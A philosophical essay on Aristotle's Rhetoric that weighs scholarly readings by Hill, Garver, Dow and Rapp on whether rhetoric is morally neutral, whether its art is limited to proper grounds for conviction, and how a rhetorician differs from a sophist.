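The conflict in I.9 is about the definition of virtue. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle calls virtue a capacity (*dunamis*) for providing and preserving good things and for conferring benefits (1366a36–b1). In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls it a settled state (*hexis*) concerned with choice, which aims at a mean that a person of practical wisdom would determine. Hill observes that the definition in the *Rhetoric* contains none of this. Because Aristotle measures virtue by usefulness there, he ranks justice and courage highest, since courage is useful to others in war and justice is useful in both war and peace. A little later, he says that taking revenge on enemies is nobler than settling with them.

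Ryan replies that *dunamis* has several senses. When Aristotle denies in the *Ethics* that virtue is a *dunamis*, he means the bare capacity to feel emotions such as anger, and virtue can still be a *dunamis* in a wider sense. Allard-Nelson goes further and argues that Aristotle chose the word deliberately. She notes that earlier in the *Rhetoric* he says that the virtues produce good things, and that people honour those who are able to do good as well as those who have already done it. He also calls the virtues states in I.6, so she thinks he had not forgotten his usual term.

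These replies largely answer the charge that Aristotle contradicts himself, but they do not show that the definition is his considered view of virtue. He introduces it with the words "as it seems", as one would introduce a common opinion. A speaker who wants to praise someone also needs to know what people honour, and in the same chapter Aristotle advises him to present people's faults as the nearest virtue.

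Ryan also argues that a wrong account of value would make a speaker less effective, just as a wrong account of pity would. But the two cases differ, because a speaker can use an accurate account of pity, or of what his audience believes about happiness, to predict how the audience will react. Knowing the truth about happiness may not help him do this. If the assembly thinks that happiness is wealth, a speaker who knows this is better prepared than one who knows only that happiness is not wealth.

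Frost (2008), in *Preliminary Reflections on the Rhetoric of Aristotle's Rhetoric*, suggests why a moral philosopher might nonetheless write chapters like these. Decent people tend to assume that others are as decent as they are, and so they lose to opponents who are willing to use tricks. If Aristotle had attached a moral warning to every device, wicked readers would have ignored the warnings and good readers would have given up devices they needed. This is a plausible guess about Aristotle's motives, but it doesn't support a moral reading of the art, since on Frost's account the devices are useful to good people because they work for anyone.

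### Garver's art of character

Garver's paper adapts a chapter of his book *Aristotle's Rhetoric: An Art of Character* (1994). He begins by saying that Aristotle says very little about the morality of rhetoric and, as far as Garver can tell, has very little interest in it. Garver thinks Aristotle instead gives an account of what it means to practise rhetoric as an art.

Garver argues that a speaker starts out wanting to win, which is an end external to the art, and that learning the art gives him a further, internal end, which is to find the available means of persuasion. Garver takes this to mean arguing well. He compares it with learning geometry at school. A pupil who may use only a straightedge and compass at first finds the rule arbitrary, because it stops him from doing things he wants to do, such as trisecting an angle. Later he realizes that working within the rule is part of doing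 geometry. Similarly, a speaker who wins by parading his client's children has persuaded the jury, but not by exercising the art. Rapp also separates internal from external ends, but Garver's internal end is more restrictive, because it excludes some methods that work.

The word "character" in the book's title refers to the connection Garver sees between arguing and being trustworthy. Booth's review of the book, *Our Best Rhetorologist*, quotes Garver's claim that Aristotle set out to "construct a civic relation between argument and ethos" (character). Garver thinks Aristotle wrote more to show legislators and citizens what good public argument is like than to train speakers. Michel Meyer, another reviewer, quotes Garver's view that people believe propositions only because they first trust the speaker. Meyer is not sure this is always so, and suggests that we often trust someone merely because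 nothing has yet made us question that trust.

As Garver makes clear, none of this means that the artful speaker is a good person: "Art and virtue are distinct masters." His evidence includes a remark in III.15 (1416b) about ways of attacking an opponent, such as praising him at length for something trivial and then briefly condemning him for something serious. Aristotle calls these methods both very artful and very unfair, which they could not be if the limits of the art were the same as the limits of decency.

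Garver thinks that rhetorical activity is valuable in itself, and that people who never develop their ability to argue leave part of their nature unused. But a valuable activity can have bad results, which is one of his reasons for saying rhetoric can never become practical wisdom. He also offers no assurance that the artful speaker will win. He compares this speaker to Aristotle's courageous man, who may be a worse soldier than someone with nothing to lose but his life. Garver says he would rather be the artful kind of speaker, but might hire the other kind if he needed a lawyer.

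Of the three, Garver comes closest to finding a limit within the art, but it limits how a speaker may persuade people, not what he may persuade them of. This limit would solve the problem that irrelevant slander raises for the neutral reading, because slander is not argument and so is not part of the practice. But the comparison with geometry does not explain why speakers should be restricted to argument. Geometers refuse to measure angles with a protractor because they want to prove things, and a measurement proves nothing. Speakers want to persuade people, which slander does. To justify a similar rule for rhetoric, Aristotle would need some connection between persuasion and proof, and he seems to assert one when he calls persuasion a sort of demonstration (1355a4–6).

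## The case that rhetoric is limited to proper grounds for conviction

In *Aristotle on the Centrality of Proof to Rhetoric* (2010), the philosopher Jamie Dow argues that Aristotle connects persuasion with proof in the first few lines of the *Rhetoric*. On this reading, which Dow developed in later papers and a book, *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2015), rhetoric is a skill in giving listeners proper grounds for conviction. Its standards concern relevance and reasoning, and do not require the speaker to be good, his cause to be just, or even his conclusion to be true.

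Dow places Aristotle between two older views. Gorgias, in his defence of Helen of Troy, compares the effect of speech on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body. Thrasymachus, another sophist, reportedly called one of his works *Knockdown Speeches*. For both, speech that overpowers an audience is good rhetoric, whether or not the audience ought to believe it. At the other extreme, Socrates argues in Plato's *Phaedrus* that a real expert in rhetoric must know the truth about his subject and understand every type of soul he might address. Aristotle asks for much less. His speaker needs reputable opinions and the ability to reason well from them.

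### The missing premise

The main evidence is a remark in Aristotle's attack on the handbook writers (1354a11–18), that only the *pisteis* belong to the art and everything else is an accessory. W. D. Ross, who edited the Greek text for Oxford, put this remark in brackets, as though it were an aside. Dow thinks that the whole argument depends on it, and reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. The handbook writers mostly teach people to speak irrelevantly.
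2. Speaking irrelevantly cannot produce a *pistis*.
3. Only *pisteis* belong to the art.
4. So the handbook writers have taught us almost none of the art.

Aristotle never states the second step, presumably because he thought it was obvious. But if *pistis* means "means of persuasion", the second step is false. Irrelevant speaking persuades people all the time, and Dow (2024) says in *Aristotle on Rhetoric and Teaching* that virtually every surviving ancient orator shows this. If *pistis* instead means "proper grounds for conviction", the step is obvious, since something that has no bearing on whether a man stole a cloak can't be a good reason to think he stole it. The third step then becomes controversial, and Dow admits that Aristotle has so far only asserted it.

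This reconstruction assumes that Aristotle was offering a careful argument. Kennedy thought Aristotle was himself being rhetorical in this chapter. Dow objects that Aristotle would then be a hypocrite, working up his own audience while condemning others for doing the same. That is a fair reason to look for a better reading first, but it isn't decisive, because Aristotle was competing with these writers for pupils. Dow (2014), in *Proof-reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, even describes a passage a page later as a kind of sales pitch for Aristotle's own teaching.

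### What the word meant

Aristotle could rely on his readers to supply the second step only if they already understood *pistis* in the stronger sense. Dow claims that they did, because that was the word's ordinary sense when it referred to something that produces conviction. His best example comes from the opening of *De Anima*, Aristotle's treatise on the soul, where Aristotle says that it is extremely difficult to get any *pistis* about the soul. Aristotle must mean that solid grounds for belief are hard to find, since poets and priests regularly got people to believe things about the soul.

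Dow also looked at how Athenian orators such as Lysias, Isocrates and Demosthenes used *pistis*, the word for something that produces conviction. He reports that he has so far found no case incompatible with the stronger sense, and several that require it. The English word "proof" comes close, except that a *pistis* can support a false conclusion.

The evidence from the orators is weaker than it looks. A litigant who offers the court a *pistis* is recommending his own evidence, so he would talk as if it deserved belief even if the word only meant "something that convinces". The passage in *De Anima* is harder to dismiss, because Aristotle is not arguing a case there.

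Dow points to the *pisteis* in the *Rhetoric* that exist before the speaker starts work. Aristotle lists laws, witnesses, contracts, testimony under torture and oaths, all of which Athenians regarded as good evidence. He leaves out a litigant's family and race, although these could easily help win a case. In I.2 Aristotle also says that each of the other arts can teach and persuade people about its own subject. This makes better sense if he means that a doctor, for example, can give good reasons for what he says about health. It would be very odd as a claim about what works on crowds, since Plato's Gorgias had boasted that trained speakers beat doctors in front of a crowd.

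Other scholars are not convinced. Rapp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, translates *pisteis* as "persuaders" or "means of persuasion". He also quotes a summary from the start of Book III (1403b10–13) that causes some difficulty for the stronger sense. Aristotle says there that people give a judgement because they are in some emotional state, because they think the speaker is a certain kind of person, or because someone has proved something. If every *pistis* gave the audience something like a proof, it would be strange to list proof as only one of the three.

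Dow answers that character and emotion supply premises too. This is easy to accept for character, because a speaker who shows in his speech that he is sensible and honest gives his listeners a reason to take his word. Whether a juror's anger gives him a reason in the same way depends on what anger is, which is a question for a theory of emotion.

A different objection concerns only the first chapter. Teachers of rhetoric called the part of a speech after the introduction and the narrative *hai pisteis*, "the proofs", and Aristotle uses the term this way in III.17. Oliver Primavesi suggested in 1987 that the phrase also has this meaning at 1354a13, and Rapp adopted the suggestion in his German commentary. On this reading, Aristotle is using his rivals' term to tell them that only one of the sections they wrote about belongs to the art, and he gives the word a new sense in the next chapter.

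Dow grants that this reading is plausible for the sentence on its own, but he has three replies. Two lines later, when Aristotle calls enthymemes the body of *pistis*, he can't mean a section of a speech, so the word would have to change its meaning almost at once. The passage would also become a series of loosely connected complaints. And a special sense is unnecessary if the ordinary one fits both chapters. The first reply is the strongest. The third works only for readers who already accept his account of the ordinary sense.

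### Three conditions

Since a *pistis* can support a false conclusion, the "proper" in "proper grounds" needs explaining. Dow gives three conditions, which come to this in plain words:

1. The audience accepts the premises, and anyone who accepted them would show good judgement in leaning towards the conclusion because of them.
2. The premises are reputable, and the argument passes some of their good standing on to the conclusion.
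3. The argument is meant to move the listener by these very features, namely the standing of the premises and their connection with the conclusion.

Suppose a prosecutor tells the jury that the defendant stood to inherit from the dead man and bought poison the day before the death. A juror who believes both things has some reason to suspect the defendant. If the prosecutor adds that the defendant's mother was a foreigner, the juror may dislike the defendant more but has no better reason to think he is a murderer.

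According to Dow, a *pistis* is a better ground for conviction the more reputable its premises are to the audience and the tighter its inference, but it must have both qualities to some degree. His 2010 version of the conditions also required that the listener be likely to follow the argument and be moved by it. His later version requires only that a *pistis* aim at this, which fits better with Aristotle's remark that a speaker may do everything the art can do and still lose.

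The conditions are permissive. The premises must be acceptable to the audience, but the speaker need not believe them. In Dow's example, an atheist can persuade Christians by appealing to the Bible. Presenting the one point in a guilty man's favor with its full force is also an exercise of the art, even when ten other facts outweigh it. Dow accepts that a speaker can manipulate people this way, by giving only one side or distorting how much each consideration matters. He even allows fallacies that an audience takes to be sound reasoning, which is a very loose use of the word "proper".

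A juror might therefore leave the court with a belief that is false but well grounded from his own point of view, as the speaker intended. So this reading does not turn the *Rhetoric* into a work of ethics, and Dow can accept Aristotle's admission that unjust people can do great harm with the art.

### Why a city provides for speeches

Dow finds a reason to accept that only proper grounds belong to the art in the lines that follow the attack on the handbook writers (1354a18–31). Aristotle says there that if all cities conducted trials as the best-governed ones do, the handbook writers would have nothing to say. His example is the Areopagus, an Athenian council that tried homicide cases and forbade speakers to go outside the subject.

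Taken at face value, the argument is empty, since people who teach irrelevance would obviously have nothing to teach where the law forbids it. Dow thinks Aristotle is relying on an idea about what rhetoric is for. Citizens have to decide on laws, policies and verdicts, and they can't do this well unless somebody makes the case for each option. Cities therefore provide for speeches, and rhetoric is the expertise in making those cases well. A well-run city would have no reason to forbid the exercise of that expertise, so any technique it would forbid is not part of rhetoric.

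It follows that a speaker cannot succeed in his role unless the judges succeed in theirs. Dow illustrates this with a contrast from cricket. A batsman plays badly if he chases a ball that passes well wide of his stumps, but the bowler has reason to bowl there because he is trying to make the batsman fail. Aristotle's speaker has no reason to draw the judges into a mistake, since his job is to help them judge.

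Dow finds the same idea in Aristotle's comparison of the juror to a ruler, which a carpenter uses to check whether his work is straight. A verdict can likewise confirm that the speaker's case was sound, but only if the jurors were in a condition to judge it. A speaker who has warped their judgment may still get the verdict he wanted, but without that confirmation.

Aristotle's remarks about the assembly fit this view. In the assembly, citizens are deciding about their own affairs, so a speaker only has to show that things are as he says (1354b29–31). In court they decide about other people's affairs, and irrelevant appeals work better. Dow takes the assembly as Aristotle's model of how rhetoric ought to work everywhere. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Dow should have made even more of this, since the handbook writers neglected the assembly precisely because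 irrelevant appeals were less useful there.

A guilty defendant in Athens was like the bowler, because he needed the jury to get it wrong. Dow describes rhetoric as helping citizens to good judgements "in line with the speaker's proposal", and for a guilty man these two aims seem to conflict. They are compatible only if a good judgement means, as Dow intends, one that the jury has reasoned out properly from what it has heard, whether or not it is correct. But this makes the harmony between speaker and judge much weaker than the cricket example suggests, because jurors presumably want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, not merely to reason well.

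A simpler explanation of the law against irrelevance is that a city might forbid it just to protect jurors, without having any view about what rhetoric is. Dow considers this interpretation in a footnote and finds it less attractive. But it is hard to dismiss, because a practice can be banned for the harm it does and still be part of an art, just as using poison gas is banned but is still a way of waging war.

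### Has Aristotle changed the subject?

Thrasymachus could reply that he and Aristotle are talking about different things. If rhetoric is the power to make people think what you want by speaking to them, then it obviously includes skill in using irrelevant material. Dow concedes that Aristotle has, in a way, changed the subject, but thinks the change is justified because Aristotle is describing the kind of rhetoric most worth having. Aristotle says that everyone thinks the laws ought to forbid irrelevance. If he is right, even his opponents want public speaking to do the job he describes.

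According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dow's book also argues from what speakers want. People who genuinely try to persuade others are not usually satisfied with getting their way, or they would be just as happy to use force. They want their listeners to endorse their case as correct. Many speakers often do want this, but a man on trial for his life would probably settle for an acquittal. The case for limiting rhetoric is much stronger from the city's point of view. It gives citizens a good reason to encourage speakers who offer evidence, but a weaker reason to deny that a successful slanderer has an art.

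Renaut (2017), in *Recension de : Jamie Dow, Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, raises a different worry. An art whose purpose is to help the city deliberate well seems to have an ethical purpose, though Dow insists that he is not attributing an ethics of rhetoric to Aristotle. Renaut adds that the book takes account of this objection, and that on Dow's view Aristotle is not trying to improve the audience morally. This seems a sufficient answer, because an institution can serve a good purpose even when some participants have bad ones, as courts do when they hear a skilled defence of a guilty client.

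The connection with the public good also depends on what the public already believes. If the jurors' premises are false, good reasoning may give them more false beliefs. Dow doubts this would be any better than leaving them alone. He thinks the connection relied on Aristotle's optimism that people usually reach the truth.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects strongly to the word "optimism". The reviewer argues that if the greater persuasiveness of truth is only a hope of Aristotle's and not part of his argument, the standards of evidence that Dow describes "have no basis". That goes too far, because irrelevant remarks and bad inferences would still be irrelevant and bad in a city full of false beliefs. But there would no longer be the same reason to expect the city to benefit. Where most citizens share a prejudice against foreigners, for example, a speaker who meets all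 three conditions may give them a well-argued version of it.

### The dispute over 1355a5–6

Aristotle supports his claim that a *pistis* is a sort of demonstration with a single short sentence, which Dow (2024) translates in *Pistis and Apodeixis* as "We are convinced most of all whenever we take something to have been demonstrated." *Apodeixis*, the Greek for "demonstration", is also Aristotle's word for strict scientific proof.

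Rapp takes the sentence to mean that the most effective way to convince people is to give them what they regard as a demonstration, which is why a speaker should concentrate on arguments. Dow takes it to mean that we regard a belief as resting on the firmest grounds when we think someone has demonstrated it. He gives three reasons for preferring this reading.

First, Rapp's version is probably false, and Aristotle seems not to have believed it. Later in the same chapter, he says that even the most exact knowledge will not easily persuade some audiences. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he observes that some people hold opinions as firmly as others hold what they know.

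Dow also thinks Rapp's version gives Aristotle a bad argument. Even if demonstrations convinced people better than anything else, it would not follow that everything that convinces people is a sort of demonstration. If penicillin were the best treatment for an infection, other treatments would not be sorts of penicillin. The argument improves if being convinced always involves thinking one has good grounds. Demonstration is then the extreme case of something all conviction shares to some degree.

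Dow's last reason concerns the next lines, where Aristotle calls the enthymeme the most *kurios* of the *pisteis*. The word can mean "powerful" or "properly so called". In I.2 Aristotle says that the speaker's character carries almost the most powerful *pistis* (1356a13), so if he means "powerful" in both places he comes close to contradicting himself. Dow therefore takes him to mean that an enthymeme is a *pistis* in the fullest sense. Rapp avoids the conflict by suggesting that enthymemes ought to matter most in a justifiable rhetoric, while character matters most with real audiences, a reading Dow calls "a stretch".

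The argument about the inference is the best of the three. The objection that exact knowledge cannot persuade some audiences is fairly easy to answer, because Aristotle is talking about people who *think* they have been given a demonstration. A crowd that can't follow a scientific proof doesn't think that, so its failure to be convinced isn't evidence against Rapp.

The same feature of the sentence limits how far it supports Dow. On his reading, convinced people believe they have good grounds, but a swindler can make them believe this when they have none. Dow therefore needs a further argument to show that the grounds must be good, not just seem good. He does not claim that this one sentence settles the wider dispute. But if he is right about it, Rapp needs other evidence that Aristotle favoured arguments because they persuade people best.

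### Rapp's minimal standard

Rapp also thinks that rhetoric has limits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he cites Aristotle's remark that some jurors "surrender to one of the litigants without really judging" (1354b34–1355a1). He suggests that the art aims at least at a genuine judgement, in which the jurors decide the question that the court put to them. A juror who votes for the more entertaining speaker has not judged whether the defendant broke the law.

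This standard doesn't depend on the meaning of *pistis*, so it would still hold even if Primavesi were right about the first chapter and Rapp were right about 1355a5–6. It also explains why Aristotle leaves slander out of the art, since slander distracts jurors from the question. That exclusion was hard to explain on the neutral reading.

Rapp describes two ways of filling in the details. On the first, which he has defended himself, arguments are central to the art, and the other means of persuasion mostly help the speaker get them across. On the second, which Dow holds, each means of persuasion must itself supply a good ground for conviction. A speaker with a long, complicated argument about a will might begin so modestly and sensibly that the jurors decide to hear him out. On the first view, it is enough that the trust he has earned gets them to listen to the argument. On Dow's view, that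 trust counts as a *pistis* only if it also gives them a reason to believe what he says, and otherwise it is an accessory, like a clear voice.

Rapp's standard is easier to meet than Dow's. It excludes distraction but not poor reasoning, because a juror who considers the right question and is persuaded by a bad argument has still judged that question, though badly. But Dow also allows fallacies that the audience takes to be sound, so in practice the two standards would exclude many of the same speeches.

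## The capacity for opposites: does the limit lie in the art or in the speaker?

Dow and Rapp both limit how a speaker may argue but leave him free to argue for a bad cause. Aristotle, however, does say that one must not persuade people of what is wrong. If this ban is part of the art, a speaker who argues for an unjust war is failing at rhetoric. If it binds only the speaker, he may be doing rhetoric very well while acting badly.

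### Arguing both sides without doing both

The ban comes in the third of Aristotle's reasons for thinking rhetoric useful (1355a29–38), where it qualifies his advice that a speaker should be able to argue either side. He then says that dialectic and rhetoric are equally concerned with opposites, but that the underlying facts are not equal, because what is true and better is naturally easier to argue for.

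Aristotle forbids speakers to persuade people of *ta phaula*, which can mean anything base, bad or inferior. W. Rhys Roberts translates the ban as "we must not make people believe what is wrong", while J. H. Freese has "one ought not to persuade people to do what is wrong". The Greek has no verb for believing or doing, so each translator supplied one. On either reading, the ban concerns what a speaker persuades his audience to believe or do, not the methods he uses. A speaker could therefore break it using only true premises and good reasoning, or comply with it while arguing dishonestly.

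In his edition of Aristotle, Kennedy notes that Aristotle's enthymemes often consist of a statement followed by a reason, introduced by the word *gar* ("for"). The ban on persuading people of what is base is a reason of this kind. It explains why a speaker should not argue both sides in practice, on the unstated assumption that one side will be base. Aristotle says a speaker should only be able to argue both sides, but later Roman writers report that the philosopher Carneades actually did so on an embassy to Rome in 155 BCE, speaking in favour of justice one day and against it the next.

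Aristotle treats the ban on persuading people of what is base as a premise he expects his students to accept already, and he does not derive it from anything about rhetoric. It also applies to people who have never studied rhetoric, such as a man who talks his brother into committing perjury. This suggests that the ban is a general rule of ethics and not a rule of the art.

The ability that Aristotle recommends also suggests that the limit lies in the speaker rather than in the art. An ability to persuade people of *opposites* must include the ability to persuade them of what is base, and Aristotle's ban forbids using it that way. Dow accordingly holds that the skill covers some arguments that a speaker ought not to use. Similarly, a doctor who swore the Hippocratic Oath promised not to give anyone a deadly drug, but he still had to know which drugs were deadly.

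Some activities have prohibitions of their own. Football's rules, for example, forbid outfield players to pick up the ball, though they are able to. But these players don't need to practise handling the ball, whereas Aristotle says a speaker needs to be good at arguing the side he must not take.

### How one art can produce opposite results

In *Metaphysics* Theta 2, Aristotle explains how a single capacity can produce opposite results. A non-rational capacity has only one effect; something hot, for instance, can only heat. An art is a rational capacity and can have contrary effects, as medicine can produce both health and disease.

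An art can produce opposites because it is a kind of knowledge, and a person who knows what something is also knows what it is to lack it. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) illustrates this with the view, common among ancient doctors, that health is a correct balance of elements in the body and disease is the lack of that balance. There are countless ways to lack it, and all they have in common is that they fall short of health. A doctor who understands the balance can therefore recognize a disease and work out how to cause one.

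When fire meets dry wood, the wood has to burn. In *Metaphysics* Theta 5, Aristotle argues that rational capacities cannot work like this. Medicine can produce both health and illness, so a doctor who met a patient would have to make him well and ill at the same time. Something else must determine the result, and Aristotle says it is desire or choice. His word for choice is *prohairesis*, the same word he uses in the *Rhetoric* for what makes someone a sophist.

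Scholars disagree about how much the art does by itself. Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin and Jonathan Beere have described a rational capacity as a power to bring about either of two contrary results. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* defends a narrower view, that exercising the art is only knowing the two contraries. On this view, to change anything, a doctor must also desire to act and work out how his knowledge applies to the particular patient. The paper's evidence includes a remark in *De Anima* that people with medical knowledge do not always heal, because something other than knowledge is in control.

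The narrower view fits the *Rhetoric* well, because the verb for "see" in Aristotle's definition of the art is *theorein*, which the article translates as "contemplate". On this view, someone who works out what would persuade a jury to convict an innocent man has already exercised the art, and giving the speech is a separate act that he must choose. The dispute doesn't affect the ban, since on either view the choice comes from outside the art.

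Theta also helps answer Socrates' argument that a man who has learned justice must be just. Something hot heats other things by being hot, but a doctor does not heal people by being healthy, and a doctor with a fever can cure another person's fever. In the same way, a speaker can know what justice is and get an innocent man acquitted without being just.

Theta alone does not show that rhetoric is neutral. Hill writes of rhetoric, "As a capacity, it therefore must be morally neutral." But Aristotle thinks that medicine and building are also capacities for contraries, and both have strict standards. He also says that medicine deals with health by its own nature and with disease only "in a sense, accidentally". If rhetoric were related in this way to just and unjust causes, it would lean towards the just ones.

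### Is rhetoric lopsided in the way that medicine is?

Garver points to a similar passage in the *Eudemian Ethics* (II.10), where Aristotle says that health is the object of medicine in accordance with nature, and disease is its object against nature. Garver also asks why people react so differently to the misuse of medicine and of rhetoric. When a doctor poisons someone, we usually blame the doctor and not medicine, but when a lawyer gets a guilty client off, we tend to blame rhetoric as well. Perhaps this is because the doctor is working against the purpose of medicine, while the lawyer has done just what his art enables him to do.

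Aristotle seems to agree that rhetoric is different. At 1355a35 he says that rhetoric and dialectic are concerned with opposites *homoios*, which Freese translates as "equally" and Roberts as "impartially". He does not refer to the *Metaphysics* here, but this is the reverse of what he says there about medicine.

It also removes an apparent contradiction between Aristotle's claim in the *Rhetoric* that only two arts draw opposite conclusions and his claim in the *Metaphysics* that every art can produce opposite results. A doctor can make a patient well or ill, but medicine does not supply arguments both that the patient is well and that he is ill. Rhetoric does supply arguments for opposite verdicts.

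The explanation of medicine's lopsidedness does not apply to rhetoric either. Disease is a lack of health, so knowing about health is enough to know what disease is. But the case against an alliance is more than the lack of a case for it. A speaker might argue for the alliance because the other city has a large fleet, and against it because that city is always quarrelling with its neighbours. Someone could know all about the fleet without knowing about the quarrels, so a speaker has to study both sides.

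Aristotle says the true and better side is easier to argue for, but he attributes this to the facts and contrasts it with rhetoric and dialectic, which are equally concerned with both sides. The advantage therefore doesn't show that rhetoric itself leans towards the truth, as a defender of the virtue reading might conclude. Similarly, a heavy wrestler has an advantage over a light one even though their teacher shows them the same holds.

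Rhetoric probably is lopsided for one pair of opposites, real and apparent enthymemes, since nobody could explain the apparent kind without first explaining the real kind. Dow cites Theta 2 on this point. An expert who can distinguish good inferences from bad ones will inevitably know something about the bad ones and be able to use them. On this view the art is mainly about good arguments and only derivatively about fallacies. This fits the reading of rhetoric as an art of proof, but it does not favour just causes, since a speaker can often find good arguments for the wrong side.

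Even if rhetoric did put just causes first, the effect would be limited. According to *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, health comes first in medicine because of how disease is defined, not because of what people want from doctors. A poisoner uses the same knowledge as a healer. So an art could have a good as its proper object and still let the expert decide whether to pursue that good.

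### One word for two kinds of speaker

Aristotle returns to choice at 1355b15–21, where he says that recognizing both the persuasive and the apparently persuasive belongs to the same art, just as recognizing both real and apparent deductions belongs to dialectic. This is because sophistry lies in the choice and not in the capacity. A dialectician and a sophist can construct the same fallacy, but the sophist chooses to use it to deceive.

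Aristotle adds that in dialectic, people call someone a dialectician because of what he is able to do and a sophist because of what he chooses to do. Rhetoric has only the word *rhetor*, "speaker" or "rhetorician", which applies to one man because of his knowledge and to another because of his choice. English uses "hacker" in a similar way, for both a gifted programmer and a thief.

The ordinary meaning of the Greek word helps to explain this, because *rhetores* already applied to both honest and dishonest speakers before Aristotle wrote about them. The *rhetores* were the men who regularly spoke in the assembly. Kennedy, in the introductory matter to Aristotle, describes them as a few ambitious individuals who tried to steer events in whatever direction they thought best for the city or for themselves.

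A debater who starts using fallacies to win stops being a dialectician, but a speaker with ulterior motives is still a rhetorician. Garver thinks this difference also has a political reason. In a dialectical exercise, a neutral observer can say whether someone is a dialectician or a sophist. In politics nobody is neutral, and calling an opponent a sophist is itself an attack, as when Aeschines called Demosthenes one. This is a good observation about politics, but Aristotle doesn't make it here, and the ordinary meaning of *rhetor* is enough to explain the difference.

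According to Hill, Lois Self argued that dialectic takes no moral stance because it has separate names for the ability and the purpose, whereas rhetoric has one name for both, so its moral purpose must be part of the art. Hill replies that Aristotle starts from the likeness between the two arts and mentions their names only as a small exception, which he introduces with the word "except". Hill is right. English has one word for both kinds of hacker, but that doesn't show that programming has a moral purpose or that it is neutral. Rhetoric's lack of a second name therefore doesn't support the neutral reading either.

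Aristotle's meaning is less clear when he calls someone a *rhetor* "according to choice", because he does not say that the choice is a bad one. In his note on Perseus, Freese takes the contrast to be between speakers who use sound arguments and speakers who use false ones, and Dow also thinks that Aristotle has an unscrupulous use of the art in mind. The parallel with the sophist makes this likely, but Aristotle could also mean anyone who makes persuasion his business, for good or ill. On either reading, the expert and the *rhetor* "according to choice" may have the same art.

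It follows from the passage that learning rhetoric does not make anyone a sophist, and that an expert must be able to recognize fallacies as well as good arguments. It does not follow that every effective trick belongs to the art. Aristotle compares the apparently persuasive with apparent deductions, which at least look like arguments. A defendant's crying child may win him the case, but the crying does not look like an argument.

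### How to tell a rhetorician from a sophist

If the difference lies in choice, an audience cannot detect a sophist by his techniques. Garver gives the example of a politician who says, "Vote for me and I'll make you rich." This could be a reasonable appeal to the voters' interests or a bribe. Garver concludes that, just as there is no art of poisoning, there is no art of sophistry, only a sophistic use of rhetoric. He adds that lawmakers therefore have no special sophistic activity to regulate, and have to deal with the damage sophists do like any other damage to the city.

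To explain what sort of choice makes a sophist, Garver turns to Aristotle's account of boasters in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (IV.7). Aristotle likewise says there that choice, not capacity, makes someone a boaster. A man who exaggerates his achievements for no particular reason is more foolish than bad. One who does it for honour is not very blameworthy, but one who does it for money is worse. People who boast for money tend to claim skills that are useful and easy to fake, such as prophecy and medicine. Garver thinks that rhetoric belongs on this list, and that a sophist is like the man who boasts for money, while an honest rhetorician is like someone who tells the truth for its own sake.

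The comparison explains why Aristotle blames the sophist's purpose more than his technique. But it can also suggest that a sophist acts from choice while a rhetorician acts from his art alone, which cannot be right if Theta 5 applies to rhetoric. An honest speaker also has to choose whether to speak and which side to support. The difference must lie in what they choose, and in whether we name a person for his art or his choice.

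Garver also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. He says a sophist can use everything a rhetorician does artfully, but later says "only the rhetorician can argue", because a sophist only tries to move people's minds. If a sophist can use the whole art, and the art consists mainly of argument, then he can argue. The first claim is closer to Aristotle, who compares the sophist to someone with a dialectician's skill but different aims. So an audience cannot conclude from a careful and relevant argument that the speaker is honest.

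### Politics and the study of character

The most promising evidence that ethics is part of the art is Aristotle's statement that rhetoric is an offshoot of dialectic and of the study of character (1356a25–27). He bases this on the abilities a speaker needs. In Roberts's translation, the speaker must reason logically, "understand human character and goodness in their various forms", and understand the emotions. The speaker therefore needs some of the knowledge that a student of ethics has.

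A speaker can understand goodness without being good. A confidence trickster, for example, may know very well what honest people are like because he imitates them. Aristotle also limits how much ethics the art can contain. Later in the same chapter, he remarks that the more correctly people handle a particular subject, the further they get from pure rhetoric. A speaker who went beyond his audience's beliefs about justice to find out what it really is would be doing ethics.

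The other evidence is *Nicomachean Ethics* I.2, which places rhetoric under politics. Aristotle says there that politics uses the other practical sciences and lays down what people are to do and not to do, and that its end, the human good, includes theirs. The virtue reading requires this to mean that rhetoric itself aims at the human good. On the neutral reading, politics only determines when speakers should use their skill.

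An example from the previous chapter helps to separate these. Aristotle says that bridle-making falls under horsemanship, and horsemanship under generalship. The rider's needs determine what counts as a good bridle, so a bridle that cannot turn the horse is badly made. The general decides whether the cavalry will attack, but an unjust attack does not make the bridles used in it any worse. A higher art can therefore set the standards of a lower one as well as decide when to use it.

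If rhetoric is like bridle-making, the city could help determine what counts as a good speech. Citizens need speeches that help them decide the question before them, so a speech that distracts them would be bad work, as Dow and Rapp think. But the justice of the cause, like the justice of a cavalry attack, would be a matter for the people who decide how to use the product. Aristotle does not apply the bridle example to rhetoric. The example shows only that politics can direct an art that has some standards of its own, and that those standards need not include the justice of the speaker's cause.

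### Cleverness and wisdom

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to find and do whatever leads to a given goal. Good and bad people alike can have it. Cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is mere villainy when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same as it, because it also requires virtue, which makes the goal the right one.

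Rhetoric looks much like a kind of cleverness that works through speech. Garver uses the comparison only to argue that practical wisdom also draws on the abilities people use in rhetoric, but that exercising them does not by itself make anyone wiser. A supporter of Self might go further and argue that rhetoric becomes complete when it is joined to virtue, as cleverness becomes part of wisdom, so a speaker without virtue has only part of the art.

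The argument fails because virtue improves a clever person's goals and not his cleverness, which a villain can have in full. Aristotle's vocabulary also counts against it. He has a name, *phronesis*, for the wisdom of a clever person with good goals. If he thought that rhetoric also became something better in a good person, we might expect him to have a name for that too, but he observes that both kinds of speaker are called *rhetor*. This is weak evidence by itself, since he was reporting ordinary usage, but it agrees with what he says about capacity and choice.

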